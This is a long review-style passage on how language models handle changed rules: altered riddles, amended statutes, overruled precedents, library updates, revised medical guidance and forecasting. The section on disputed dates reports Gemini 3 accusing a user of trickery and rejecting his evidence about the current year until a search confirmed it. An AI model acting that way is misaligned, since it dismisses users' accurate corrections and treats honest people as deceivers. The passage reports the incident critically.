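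The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In about nine-tenths of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this, but the other eight models each did it in more than a third of their answers to altered riddles. All nine ran without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so these results show what models do when they answer quickly.

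Doing better on ordinary cases doesn't reliably protect a model from this. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases altered to include subtle evidence against the most obvious diagnosis. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate on ordinary cases but also among the most easily misled on the altered ones, and the study found no meaningful link between a model's size and its robustness.

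Open-weight models, at least, also still struggle with arithmetic in other number bases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem in base ten and base seven, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models eventually solved every base-ten addition, but on average they failed to solve 40% of the base-seven multiplications in any of the 32 attempts. The gap is partly because multiplication is harder than addition in any base. One small model solved only 8% of three-digit base-seven additions on the first attempt but 98% within 32, which suggests that it could do these sums, but not reliably.

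Models released well after 2023 therefore still do worse on altered tasks, although GPT-4's own scores are out of date. The claim that long reasoning makes the drop worse is based on models from 2025, and even for those the results were mixed. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Reversion, difficulty or a suspected typing error?

A lower score on an altered task could mean that the model reverted to the old rule, that the new version is harder in itself, or that the model suspected a mistake in the question and answered what it thought the user had meant. These explanations lead to different predictions:

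| Explanation | Likely wrong answer to 27 + 62 in base nine | If new symbols replace the familiar ones | If the prompt confirms that the change is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | 89 | The drop disappears | The drop mostly remains |
| Harder task | Varied, such as 80 (a forgotten carry) | The drop remains | The drop remains |
| Suspected typing error | 89 | The drop disappears | The drop disappears |

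Wrong answers are informative only if the evaluator records the answers themselves, not just that they were wrong. An answer of 108 would suggest that the model mixed the two bases, since adding in base ten and converting only the result to base nine gives 108.

Difficulty clearly plays a part in arithmetic. A sample answer in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) adds 66 and 50 in base seven by converting them to 48 and 35, adding to get 83, and converting back to 146. The answer is right, but it takes three conversions that a base-ten sum doesn't need. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about musicians who recall a melody in its usual key before transposing it. They add that relying on such extra steps may itself show that a model has learned the task too narrowly.

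The riddles are better evidence of reversion because the altered versions were easier for people. Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% and asking for the rest. When models had memorised a riddle, they were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its altered version, a pattern that difficulty alone wouldn't produce.

A result from Jang and colleagues is also evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the lower scores on altered problems. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, it scored 53.7% on the altered AIME problems and 31.1% on the originals, so the altered problems seem to have needed less reasoning. When the model reasoned at its usual, greater length, its score rose to 75.4% on the originals but fell to 33.3% on the altered problems.

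Jang and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation by telling the same model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. Three versions of this hint raised its scores on altered mathematics problems by 3 to 12 points, while the gaps to the original problems were 42 and 53 points. Suspecting a typing error may therefore explain some of the model's failures, but probably not most of them, unless the model also distrusted the hint. Correcting an apparent mistake is often sensible when a stranger types a famous puzzle slightly wrong, but it is much harder to defend when the altered rule comes from an official document.

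Replacing familiar symbols with new ones shows more directly whether errors come from old habits or from difficulty. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language and programs to run. In one variant, the familiar operators trade meanings, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators, and only the supplied rules define them. Accuracy reached 90% under the standard rules and fell by up to 40 to 60 points with altered rules and more complicated programs.

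In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) simplified the task to deciding whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. Dividing by zero is normally an error, for example, but if / means multiplication, 5 / 0 causes no error. They also chose new symbols that are each a single token, since the earlier ones had made programs longer for the models to read. Open-source coding models still did especially badly with both the swapped and the new symbols.

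Both papers attribute the failures to habits from training. That fits the swapped operators, but a new symbol has no old meaning to revert to, so reversion can't explain the failures with new symbols. At least part of the loss must come from the unfamiliar notation. A fair estimate of reversion would be the loss when the operators swap meanings minus the loss when new symbols replace them in the same programs.

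Even that additional loss would include any cases in which the model took the swap for a mistake. The riddle results would include such cases too, since the prompt demanded one definitive answer and gave models little room to say that the question looked like a misremembered riddle. Repeating both experiments while telling the model that the change is deliberate would show how much of the remaining drop is reversion.

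## When a law is amended, does the model reason under the right version?

The applicable version of an amended statute usually depends on when the events in a case took place. A model may therefore need a version newer than any it was trained on, or older than the one it learned best.

*NitiBench+* (2026) compared the statutes that Thai courts had cited with the text in force on September 1, 2026, and found that most decisions cite law that has since changed. It also checked 53 sets of legal test questions from 19 jurisdictions. The reference answers cite statutes in 44 of them, but only nine sets record which version, and none tests whether a model uses the right one.

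### With the version in force in the context

The case of the tenant's emailed objection is one of 312 questions for which Prior and colleagues did grade which version the model used. They took consecutive versions of provisions from six German statutes and had Gemini 3 Pro write cases whose outcome depends on which version applies. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and kept 312. In 115 of these, the governing version took effect after November 1, 2024, the cutoff the researchers set for ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

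Both models answered these 115 questions from memory, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that filter by date. In both retrieval systems, a program first finds the date of the events in the question and keeps only the versions of the law in force on that date. The model then names the statute that applies. One system searches that statute for the six passages most similar to the question and gives the model the full sections they come from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose the sections.

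Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version of the law applied, each from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of answers with a perfect score.

| Model and source of the law | Outcome | Reasoning | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory only | 40.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47.0 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
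| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and similarity search | 83.5 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83.5 | 46.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory only | 24.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.5 | 17.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and similarity search | 87.0 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83.5 | 49.6 | 71.3 |

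With the right text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome more than twice as often, and its share of fully correct reasoning rose from zero to almost half. Answering these questions requires deciding a case rather than restating a provision, so the text did change what the models inferred.

The average marks look better than the perfect ones. With date-filtered retrieval, both models averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four criteria. If half the answers earned a 1 for reasoning and the average was at least 0.78, the other half must have averaged at least 0.56:

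(0.78 − 0.50 × 1) / 0.50 = 0.56

Many of the imperfect answers were therefore probably incomplete or partly mistaken, and did not apply the old law throughout. Gemini's marks seem reliable, because a legal expert who independently scored 192 answers agreed closely with them on outcomes, though less closely on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

About a quarter of the answers still didn't get full marks for using the right version, even though the filter had removed all the others. Either the search missed the relevant section and the model answered from memory, or the model had the new text in its context and reverted to the old rule anyway. Only the second failure is reversion, and the marks don't distinguish it from the first.

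*BLT* (2023), an older experiment, tested for the simplest form of reversion. It made a small but legally important change to a subsection of the US Code, put the changed text in the prompt and asked models to return that subsection. Several models sometimes returned the original wording. Claude 2.1 did so in 17 of 1,000 trials, which is rare but worrying for a lawyer who needs the model to use the amended text.

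### Looking up a value and deciding a case

Date-filtered retrieval works almost perfectly when the model only has to copy a number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) collected 32,436 versions of articles from French tax law. Article 219, for example, sets the standard corporate tax rate, which was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. Successive versions of an article are often identical except for one number, so the system has to use the date because a similarity search can hardly tell them apart.

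Eleven models answered 209 questions about thresholds, allowances and rates on particular dates. They got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% with the current version of the relevant article of law, and 98.3% when the system found the article and selected the version for the date. The two low scores are not very informative because, while selecting the questions, Cymbler and colleagues had dropped any that one of the models answered correctly from memory, and nearly all those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that nearly all the models, large and small and from six months to two years old, could read the right value once they had the right version.

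The German questions require more than that, and only about half the answers to them earned full marks for reasoning. The two studies scored answers differently, so the 98% and 50% figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that once retrieval succeeds, most of the remaining difficulty is in applying the text.

Ordinary web search is a poor substitute for a date filter. Prior and colleagues also wrote 197 questions that must be answered under an older version of the law. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, while the other methods showed no significant difference. One likely reason is that models seldom specify the right period when they search. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal search agents rarely put a date in their queries, and reports training one that consistently does.

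### Questions that need several provisions

Of the 197 questions about older law, 113 depend on one provision. In one of them, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge, which was unlawful until a new exception took effect that August. The other 84 need several provisions. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and causes a loss of €1.2 million. The model has to establish the auditor's duty, the breach and the loss from several sections of the Commercial Code, and then apply the €1 million liability cap in force at the time instead of the later €1.5 million cap.

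Prior and colleagues gave these questions to newer models. The table shows the percentage of perfect marks with the date filter and similarity search, first for one provision and then for several.

| Model | Outcome | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 72.6 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.8 / 73.8 | 53.1 / 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.4 / 39.3 | 33.6 / 7.1 |

Prior and colleagues conclude that, when given the law for the right date, current models are "generally capable of the necessary legal reasoning". They base this on average outcome marks, which fell only modestly when a question needed several provisions. Only ChatGPT-5.2's fall with similarity search, from 0.73 to 0.60, was statistically significant. But the rate of fully correct reasoning fell much more, by about half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by more than half for the other two models.

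Part of that fall comes from errors adding up over several steps, as they do in multi-hop questions. If Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 53% chance of handling each of two provisions perfectly, it would handle both perfectly 28% of the time, almost exactly its score.

Missing text may explain another part of the drop. ChatGPT-5.2, which was instructed to decline when it had insufficient information, declined to answer 10% of the one-provision questions and 24% of the others. That increase is nearly as large as the drop in its correct outcomes, so its main problem may have been that the search missed sections it needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 never declined with this search, and its reasoning marks still fell.

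The conclusion therefore holds better for verdicts than for the arguments behind them. It also rests partly on law that the models could have learned in training. Prior and colleagues found too few amendments after November 2024 to write questions that both involve several provisions and rely on law newer than the models, so their study doesn't test whether models can carry the effects of a new statute through several sections.

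### When only the amendment is available

All of these systems search a collection of *consolidated* statutes, in which someone has already worked each amendment into the text. Such a collection may be out of date or not exist. Germany's official website publishes only current versions, and one act that took effect in May 2024 was still missing from the consolidated text in July 2025. Courts can also apply an outdated version. In 2019 a higher administrative court restricted matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium based on noise limits that had changed two years earlier.

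Both examples come from Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, who tested whether a model could do the consolidation itself. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the existing text of a provision and an instruction from the federal law gazette, such as one to replace "3,000" with "5,000". The result matched the official new text exactly for 50.3% of 908 amended provisions. For 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging 2.8 per chain, the final text was exact in 20.5%. A mistake early in a chain can make the next amendment impossible to apply, for example when the second amendment changes a sentence that the first should have inserted.

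An exact match is a strict standard, so a legal expert examined 100 of the inexact results. Just over half had little or no legal effect. Another 36 changed the meaning of the section materially, and 12 affected someone's rights. If this sample is typical of single amendments, about a quarter of all attempts produced a text with a materially different meaning:

0.497 inexact × 0.48 with a material change ≈ 0.24

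Automatic similarity measures almost completely failed to detect this, scoring the results at about 97% on average. They are a poor guide because a single word can decide a case, as the choice between "schriftlich" and "in Textform" does for the tenant's email.

Some of the errors came from extracting the amendments from PDF files with several columns. The researchers blame this step in particular for the worst results, in the Income Tax Act, where only 30% of single amendments came out exact, compared with 76% in the Criminal Code. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model from early 2025. Still, when an operator retrieves only the amending act, the model may reason correctly from a rule that it has reconstructed wrongly.

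A date filter also depends on a correct record of which text replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examined what happens when that record has a gap, using internet standards rather than statutes. Models had to check answers that cited an outdated standard, with the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and its replacement in the context. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the context also included a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9.

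When told that the record was incomplete, both models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also raised some false alarms. They could evidently work out which standard was current, but had mostly accepted an official-looking label instead. In a legal retrieval system, a wrong date on a document could mislead a model in a similar way, even when the correct text is beside it.

### Choosing between two known laws

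A date filter helps the user by selecting the version of the law that applies before the model reads anything, but it means the model doesn't have to make that choice. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, to test how models choose a version by themselves.

China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021, replacing separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. The earlier statutes generally still govern events before that date, with exceptions such as when the Code fills a gap. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016 may therefore have to apply the old law. The court applied the old statutes in half of the judgments and the Code in the other half.

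A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the provisions that apply, in the right version. Its score is:

score = provisions named in the right version / all provisions that the court or the model selected

If the court cited two articles of the old Contract Law and the model names one correctly but gives the Civil Code's version of the other, the score is 50%. The models answered from memory, without retrieval. The table shows their average scores, in percent, with long reasoning switched on. For the last column, the prompt included an extra sentence reminding the model to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively.

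| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0 | 9.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |

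In 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, the model applied the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. Ignorance of the old law doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the transition rules. But both tests offered two options and raised the issue directly, which makes them much easier than noticing during a contract dispute that the date matters.

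More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3% on old-law cases at every effort setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 13% and 15%. GPT-5.4 improved from 2.1% without reasoning to 23.7% at high effort, but Qwen3-30B fell from 29.2% without long reasoning to 2.0% with it.

The reminder worked best when combined with reasoning. It raised GPT-5.4 to only 8.7% with reasoning off, but to 44.4% at low reasoning effort. Qwen3-30B also did better with the reminder when it used long reasoning than when it used none. A stronger hint that summarised the transition rules raised most models' scores further, with Qwen3-80B reaching 51.2%. Huang and colleagues infer that the models have the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability but settle on the newer law too quickly to use them.

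That is plausible, but the hints were tested only on old-law cases. A hint that merely made models favor the old law would also raise those scores, but it would lower scores on new-law cases. Results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, give some reason for concern. As reasoning effort rose from none to the second-highest setting, its score rose from 2.9% to 36.0% on old-law cases but fell from 80.3% to 61.4% on new-law cases. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model was probably not just shifting its preference, but the hints still need to be tested on new-law cases.

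The newer models still favored the Civil Code. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort had the best score on old-law cases, 41.0%, but scored 68.2% when the new law governed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32% on old-law cases, far above Claude Opus 4.6.

### Do models cling to the older rule?

The Chinese results are evidence against a bias toward old rules. In the German questions about recent amendments, the models applied superseded law because the new law was missing from their memory. In the Chinese cases, they had both laws in memory and applied the newer one too often. A model that, without other guidance, applies whatever its training has led it to treat as current law would explain both results.

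A model doesn't always default to the newest law in its training data, however. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, and the errors tended to follow the pre-amendment law. ChatGPT answered all 20 cases on contract formation correctly. The amendment was years old by then, so it was probably in the models' training data, but the study suggests that decades of older court decisions outweighed it.

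With ten cases, one answer moves a score by ten points, so this is weak evidence. But a much-discussed civil code and an amendment surrounded by old case law could well pull models in opposite directions. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), the LawShift benchmark also showed that models fell back on outdated concepts from their training data when reasoning about amended statutes.

The direction matters for anyone writing instructions for a legal assistant, because "Always apply the newest law" would correct the error about the tenant's email but create errors in cases from before the amendment.

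TALD-Bench can't show whether a model absorbs a statute it reads for the first time, because both laws were already in the models' memory and neither was in the context. The German study tests new law in the context but removes the competing version. A direct test of scope would place both versions and their dates in the context and ask about events before and after the change. Prior and colleagues came closest when they switched off the date filter for some questions. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the cause could be that the search returned the wrong version or that the model chose wrongly between several.

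### When a court overturns its own precedent

In common-law countries, a rule can also change when a court overrules an earlier decision. No one then issues a consolidated text, so a reader has to find the change in the later opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models can do this, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave five models the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and asked which case or cases it had overruled.

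Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named all the overruled cases 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. Some wrong answers named a case that the opinion only discussed, and others gave just one of several overruled cases. Qwen3-235B was right only 2% of the time despite ranking near the top of a benchmark for long documents, so the setup may have been faulty.

The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 answered yes in 75% of the pairs. Gemini answered yes in only 42% and "unknown" in 131 of the 236. Gemini had correctly named the overruled case in 73% of the pairs, so in at least 31% it could identify the case but didn't confirm the overruling when the question was asked this way.

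When asked the reverse question, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time. Answering that requires only comparing two years, so it is weak evidence that the models understood the opinions.

GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards, but in only 6 of 17 from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle more with the language and citation style of old opinions. Another explanation is that GPT-5 already knew many of the modern overrulings, which textbooks discuss at length. Running the same questions without the opinions would show how much of the score came from reading them. Gemini's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%, which suggests that a model can overcome the difficulty of old legal language.

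Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report a change in the law. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models to decide a new dispute under the later precedent. A model that had correctly named the overruled case could still argue from it when deciding such a dispute.

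## What happens when software, medical guidance or public institutions change?

Checking whether a model has applied an amended statute requires a lawyer, or another model used in place of one. Checking whether it has applied a software change is easier, because an evaluator can install the new version of a library (a collection of ready-made functions that programs call) and run the model's code with it.

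An upgrade can break existing code in two ways, which Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, call syntactic and behavioural. A syntactic change alters how a program calls a function, for example by renaming or removing it, and old code usually stops with an error. A behavioural change leaves the call as it was but alters what the function does. Their example comes from lodash, a JavaScript library, and concerns a call that picks random items from a list:

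```
_.sample(["Maria", "Ben", "Aisha", "Tom"], 3)

lodash 3.10.1:    three names, such as ["Tom", "Maria", "Aisha"]
lodash 4.17.21:   one name, such as "Maria"
```

Neither version reports an error, but if a later line uses the length of the result to count the people picked, under the new version that line will count the letters in "Maria" and get 5. A model can handle a new name by replacing one word with another, but to handle a new behaviour it has to work out which later lines relied on the old result.

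### New names for old functions

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues simulated an update to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, by changing only the names of its functions. In one version, np.mean became np.mean_v2, and in the other it became np.Mean, with every other function renamed in the same way. They gave Qwen3.5 models of six sizes up to ten attempts at each of up to 159 problems, and warned in the prompt that code ignoring the new documentation would not work.

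Some of the documentation stated the renaming rule, while the rest only listed the functions' new names and arguments. The researchers ran each program on the altered library, then changed any new names back and ran it on ordinary NumPy. The second run shows which programs failed only because they used old names and which didn't solve the problem. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the capital-letter version.

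| Model | Ordinary NumPy, no update | Rule stated | Names listed | Names listed: would work only under the old names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 67 | 37 | 6 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74 | 47 | 14 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 81 | 68 | 36 | 23 |

When the documentation stated the rule, almost no programs failed only because they used old names. When it only listed the names, the 4B model was four times as likely to write a program that would work only with the old names as to write a correct one, even though it could have looked up each name. The suffix caused much less trouble. With names listed, the 35B model solved 70% of the problems it attempted, and none of its failures came from old names alone. De Bosschere and colleagues suggest that the suffix is easier to apply, or more believable as an update.

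These failures are a shallow kind of reversion, because no function behaved differently and the models didn't have to reason differently about any of the problems.

### Reading about real updates

Real updates are more varied. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 of them from Python libraries and asked 11 older models, including GPT-4o mini, to write a short example using each updated function. Given only a description of the change, the models adopted it at least partly in 75% of their examples, and 43% of those examples ran. With the full documentation the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying them gives the rough share of all examples that both adopted the update and ran:

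0.93 × 0.66 ≈ 0.61

For functions whose name, parameters or return type had changed, the result was only about 51%. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what a model remembers, but their error counts give this explanation limited support. Even after the models had reasoned step by step and checked their own code, they ignored the update in 195 of 2,970 examples. In about 32 of these (16%), they used only the old function. In another 42%, they left out what the update required, which for a modified function can amount to using the old version. In another 781 examples, they adopted the update but their code failed to run, most often because of wrong parameters. As in TRACK's code problems, models could use the new information and still not write a working program.

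Code that runs may not depend on the update. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 670 problems for which invented updates are useful, such as an option that makes NumPy's argsort function sort in reverse order. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the updated function and fails at least one with the old function. Documentation in the context helped models solve these problems. But a new option leaves the old calls valid, so many of the updates added a rule without contradicting an existing one.

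*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that changes of behaviour are harder. It tests models on 328 problems tied to particular library versions. Models did best on changes of behaviour, solving roughly 55% to 65% of them, and worst on new features, solving 25% to 50%. However, the researchers deliberately chose versions that most of the models had seen in training, so a model could remember the right behaviour without reading about it. Changes of behaviour were also the rarest type of problem. Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's overall score from 48.5% to 58.5%, but the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so this gain understates how much the right page can help.

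*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning. Telling a model which library version the code used made no measurable difference. Adding documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but it described the function the code needed, with the function's name removed. Most of the gain may therefore have come from showing the model which function was needed, rather than from showing it that anything had changed.

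Cipollone and colleagues also point out that a coding assistant may never start retrieval. It looks up documentation when it detects a gap in its knowledge, but if an old call still runs under the new version, nothing prompts a lookup.

### Programs that run and are wrong

A test that only checks whether code runs would miss the lodash change. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied changes of this kind in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one, Python's sum function returns a more accurate total, which no longer matches the totals stored in a company's ledger. The task is to repair a program so that it still does what the business requires.

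In one experiment, models wrote whole programs, and researchers measured how often a check accepted wrong programs that ran without errors. A check using typical inputs accepted 52% of such programs from gpt-oss-20b. Adding one input that targeted the change described in the release notes cut this to 11%. GPT-5.6-luna, a newer low-cost model, wrote few wrong programs, but the check accepted a larger share of them, 71% with typical inputs alone and 48% with the targeted input added.

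The researchers also had a model write test inputs from the release notes, and these exposed wrong repairs nearly as well as the researchers' own. The model was worse at identifying which inputs still required the old output. It often said that the old output no longer mattered for exactly the inputs that revealed the change. It had found where the software behaved differently, but apparently made an error of scope, in the terms of the tenancy example, by treating a change in the tool as a change in what the business needed.

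Often there is no release note to retrieve. Chen, Bi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities were documented. The changed code is always available, but in their 100 cases the median difference between two library versions was 115,866 lines. Their system runs a failing test under both versions, looks for a call whose result differs, and gives the model the changed code relevant to that call. This raised the average pass rate by up to 17% relative to a coding agent that had to find the evidence itself.

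### Revised medical guidance

Medical evidence can change without fully reversing. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) drew questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a treatment. Its MedRevQA dataset labels each review's verdict as supported, refuted or not enough information. The verdict had changed on 512 of 1,535 questions, and those 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA.

The old verdicts on those 512 questions were 152 supported, 123 refuted and 237 undecided, and the new ones are 221, 131 and 160. These totals are enough to work out how many verdicts were truly reversed. All 237 undecided questions must have moved to supported or refuted, and the 160 that are now undecided must have come from the 275 that once had a definite answer. That leaves:

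275 − 160 = 115 questions

Only 22% of the changed verdicts switched between supported and refuted. In the most common change, later studies settled an open question. *MedREQAL* (2024) gives the example of a 2016 review that lacked enough evidence and its 2023 update, which reached a positive verdict. It also found that models tended to cite rather old studies when answering from memory.

Those datasets were built to test what models remember. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead gave 14 models an earlier clinical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline in the context. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 guideline revisions, such as new doses, thresholds or groups of eligible patients. GPT-5 judged whether each response recognised the revision, was clinically correct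 and incorporated the revision in full. The table shows the results for four models, in percent.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

Even the strongest model scored 20 points lower on incorporating all of a revision than on recognising it. Reverting to old guidance explains little of this gap, at least for Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its responses and mixed old and new guidance in 4.5%. Together these account for at most about a quarter of the 41.5% of responses that were incomplete. Other responses left out a condition, misstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to the wrong group of patients.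 Longer recommendations were also less likely to be reproduced in full, as one would expect if models were dropping details.

An instruction to prioritise the new evidence had the effects this explanation predicts. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the responses and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. The models only wrote recommendations, so ChronoEvo tests whether a model can restate a revised rule completely, but not whether it would then make the right decision about a patient just above a new threshold.

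### New office-holders and new powers

When Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" changed, but the powers of the office did not. Changing those powers would change what any prime minister can do.

For example, under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, a prime minister who wanted an early election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons. If 250 of the 650 members opposed the election, they could defeat the motion, because it needed 434 votes and only 400 members remained. Since the act was repealed in 2022, the prime minister can ask the monarch to dissolve Parliament without a vote, so the same 250 members would have no motion to defeat. The change also affects questions that don't mention elections, such as how much a small coalition partner can demand from the government.

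Researchers have often studied changes of the first kind, such as a new officeholder, and the UK prime minister is a stock example in work on updating models. None of the studies discussed so far tests the second kind, a change of rules, in a public institution. The nearest evidence comes from tests on amended statutes, but those concern private disputes, taxes and crimes more than who may do what within a government.

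### When a model disputes the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not get it to agree that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that its replies rejected his evidence until a Google search confirmed the year. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with models about who their political leaders were.

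*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked the same model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and the model then turned to editing it for flow and clarity. So a model can work from a document without treating it as true.

These anecdotes don't show how often this happens. In the larger experiment by Wallat and colleagues, models accepted most true paragraphs about facts that had changed in 2025. But the mistake is revealing because the model could have avoided it without any document. People only use a frozen model after its training data ends, so it should treat the current date as later than anything in that data.

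### Do forecasts move properly with the news?

A news story often changes how likely something is without settling it, so a forecaster has to decide how much to change their forecast. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models with human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They paired questions with news items to make 1,613 test cases, and asked models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for a forecast before and after showing them the news. The models often changed their forecasts in the right direction, but by much less than the people did.

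Part of that difference may come from the study's design. The models saw one news item, usually just its headline, while the human forecasts reflected everything people had learned since the question opened. For one of the two confidence measures, the models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change from 60% to 65%.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found the opposite problem when they gave small models several real news articles. They scored forecasts against what eventually happened, using the Brier score:

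Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.159 without news and 0.250 with it. Adding news raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127.

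The news did contain useful information, since the model became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But the model seems to have treated almost any article on the subject as strong evidence that the event would happen. Using a prompt that stressed how rarely such events occur and filtering the articles more strictly improved the score to 0.184, which was still worse than using no news.

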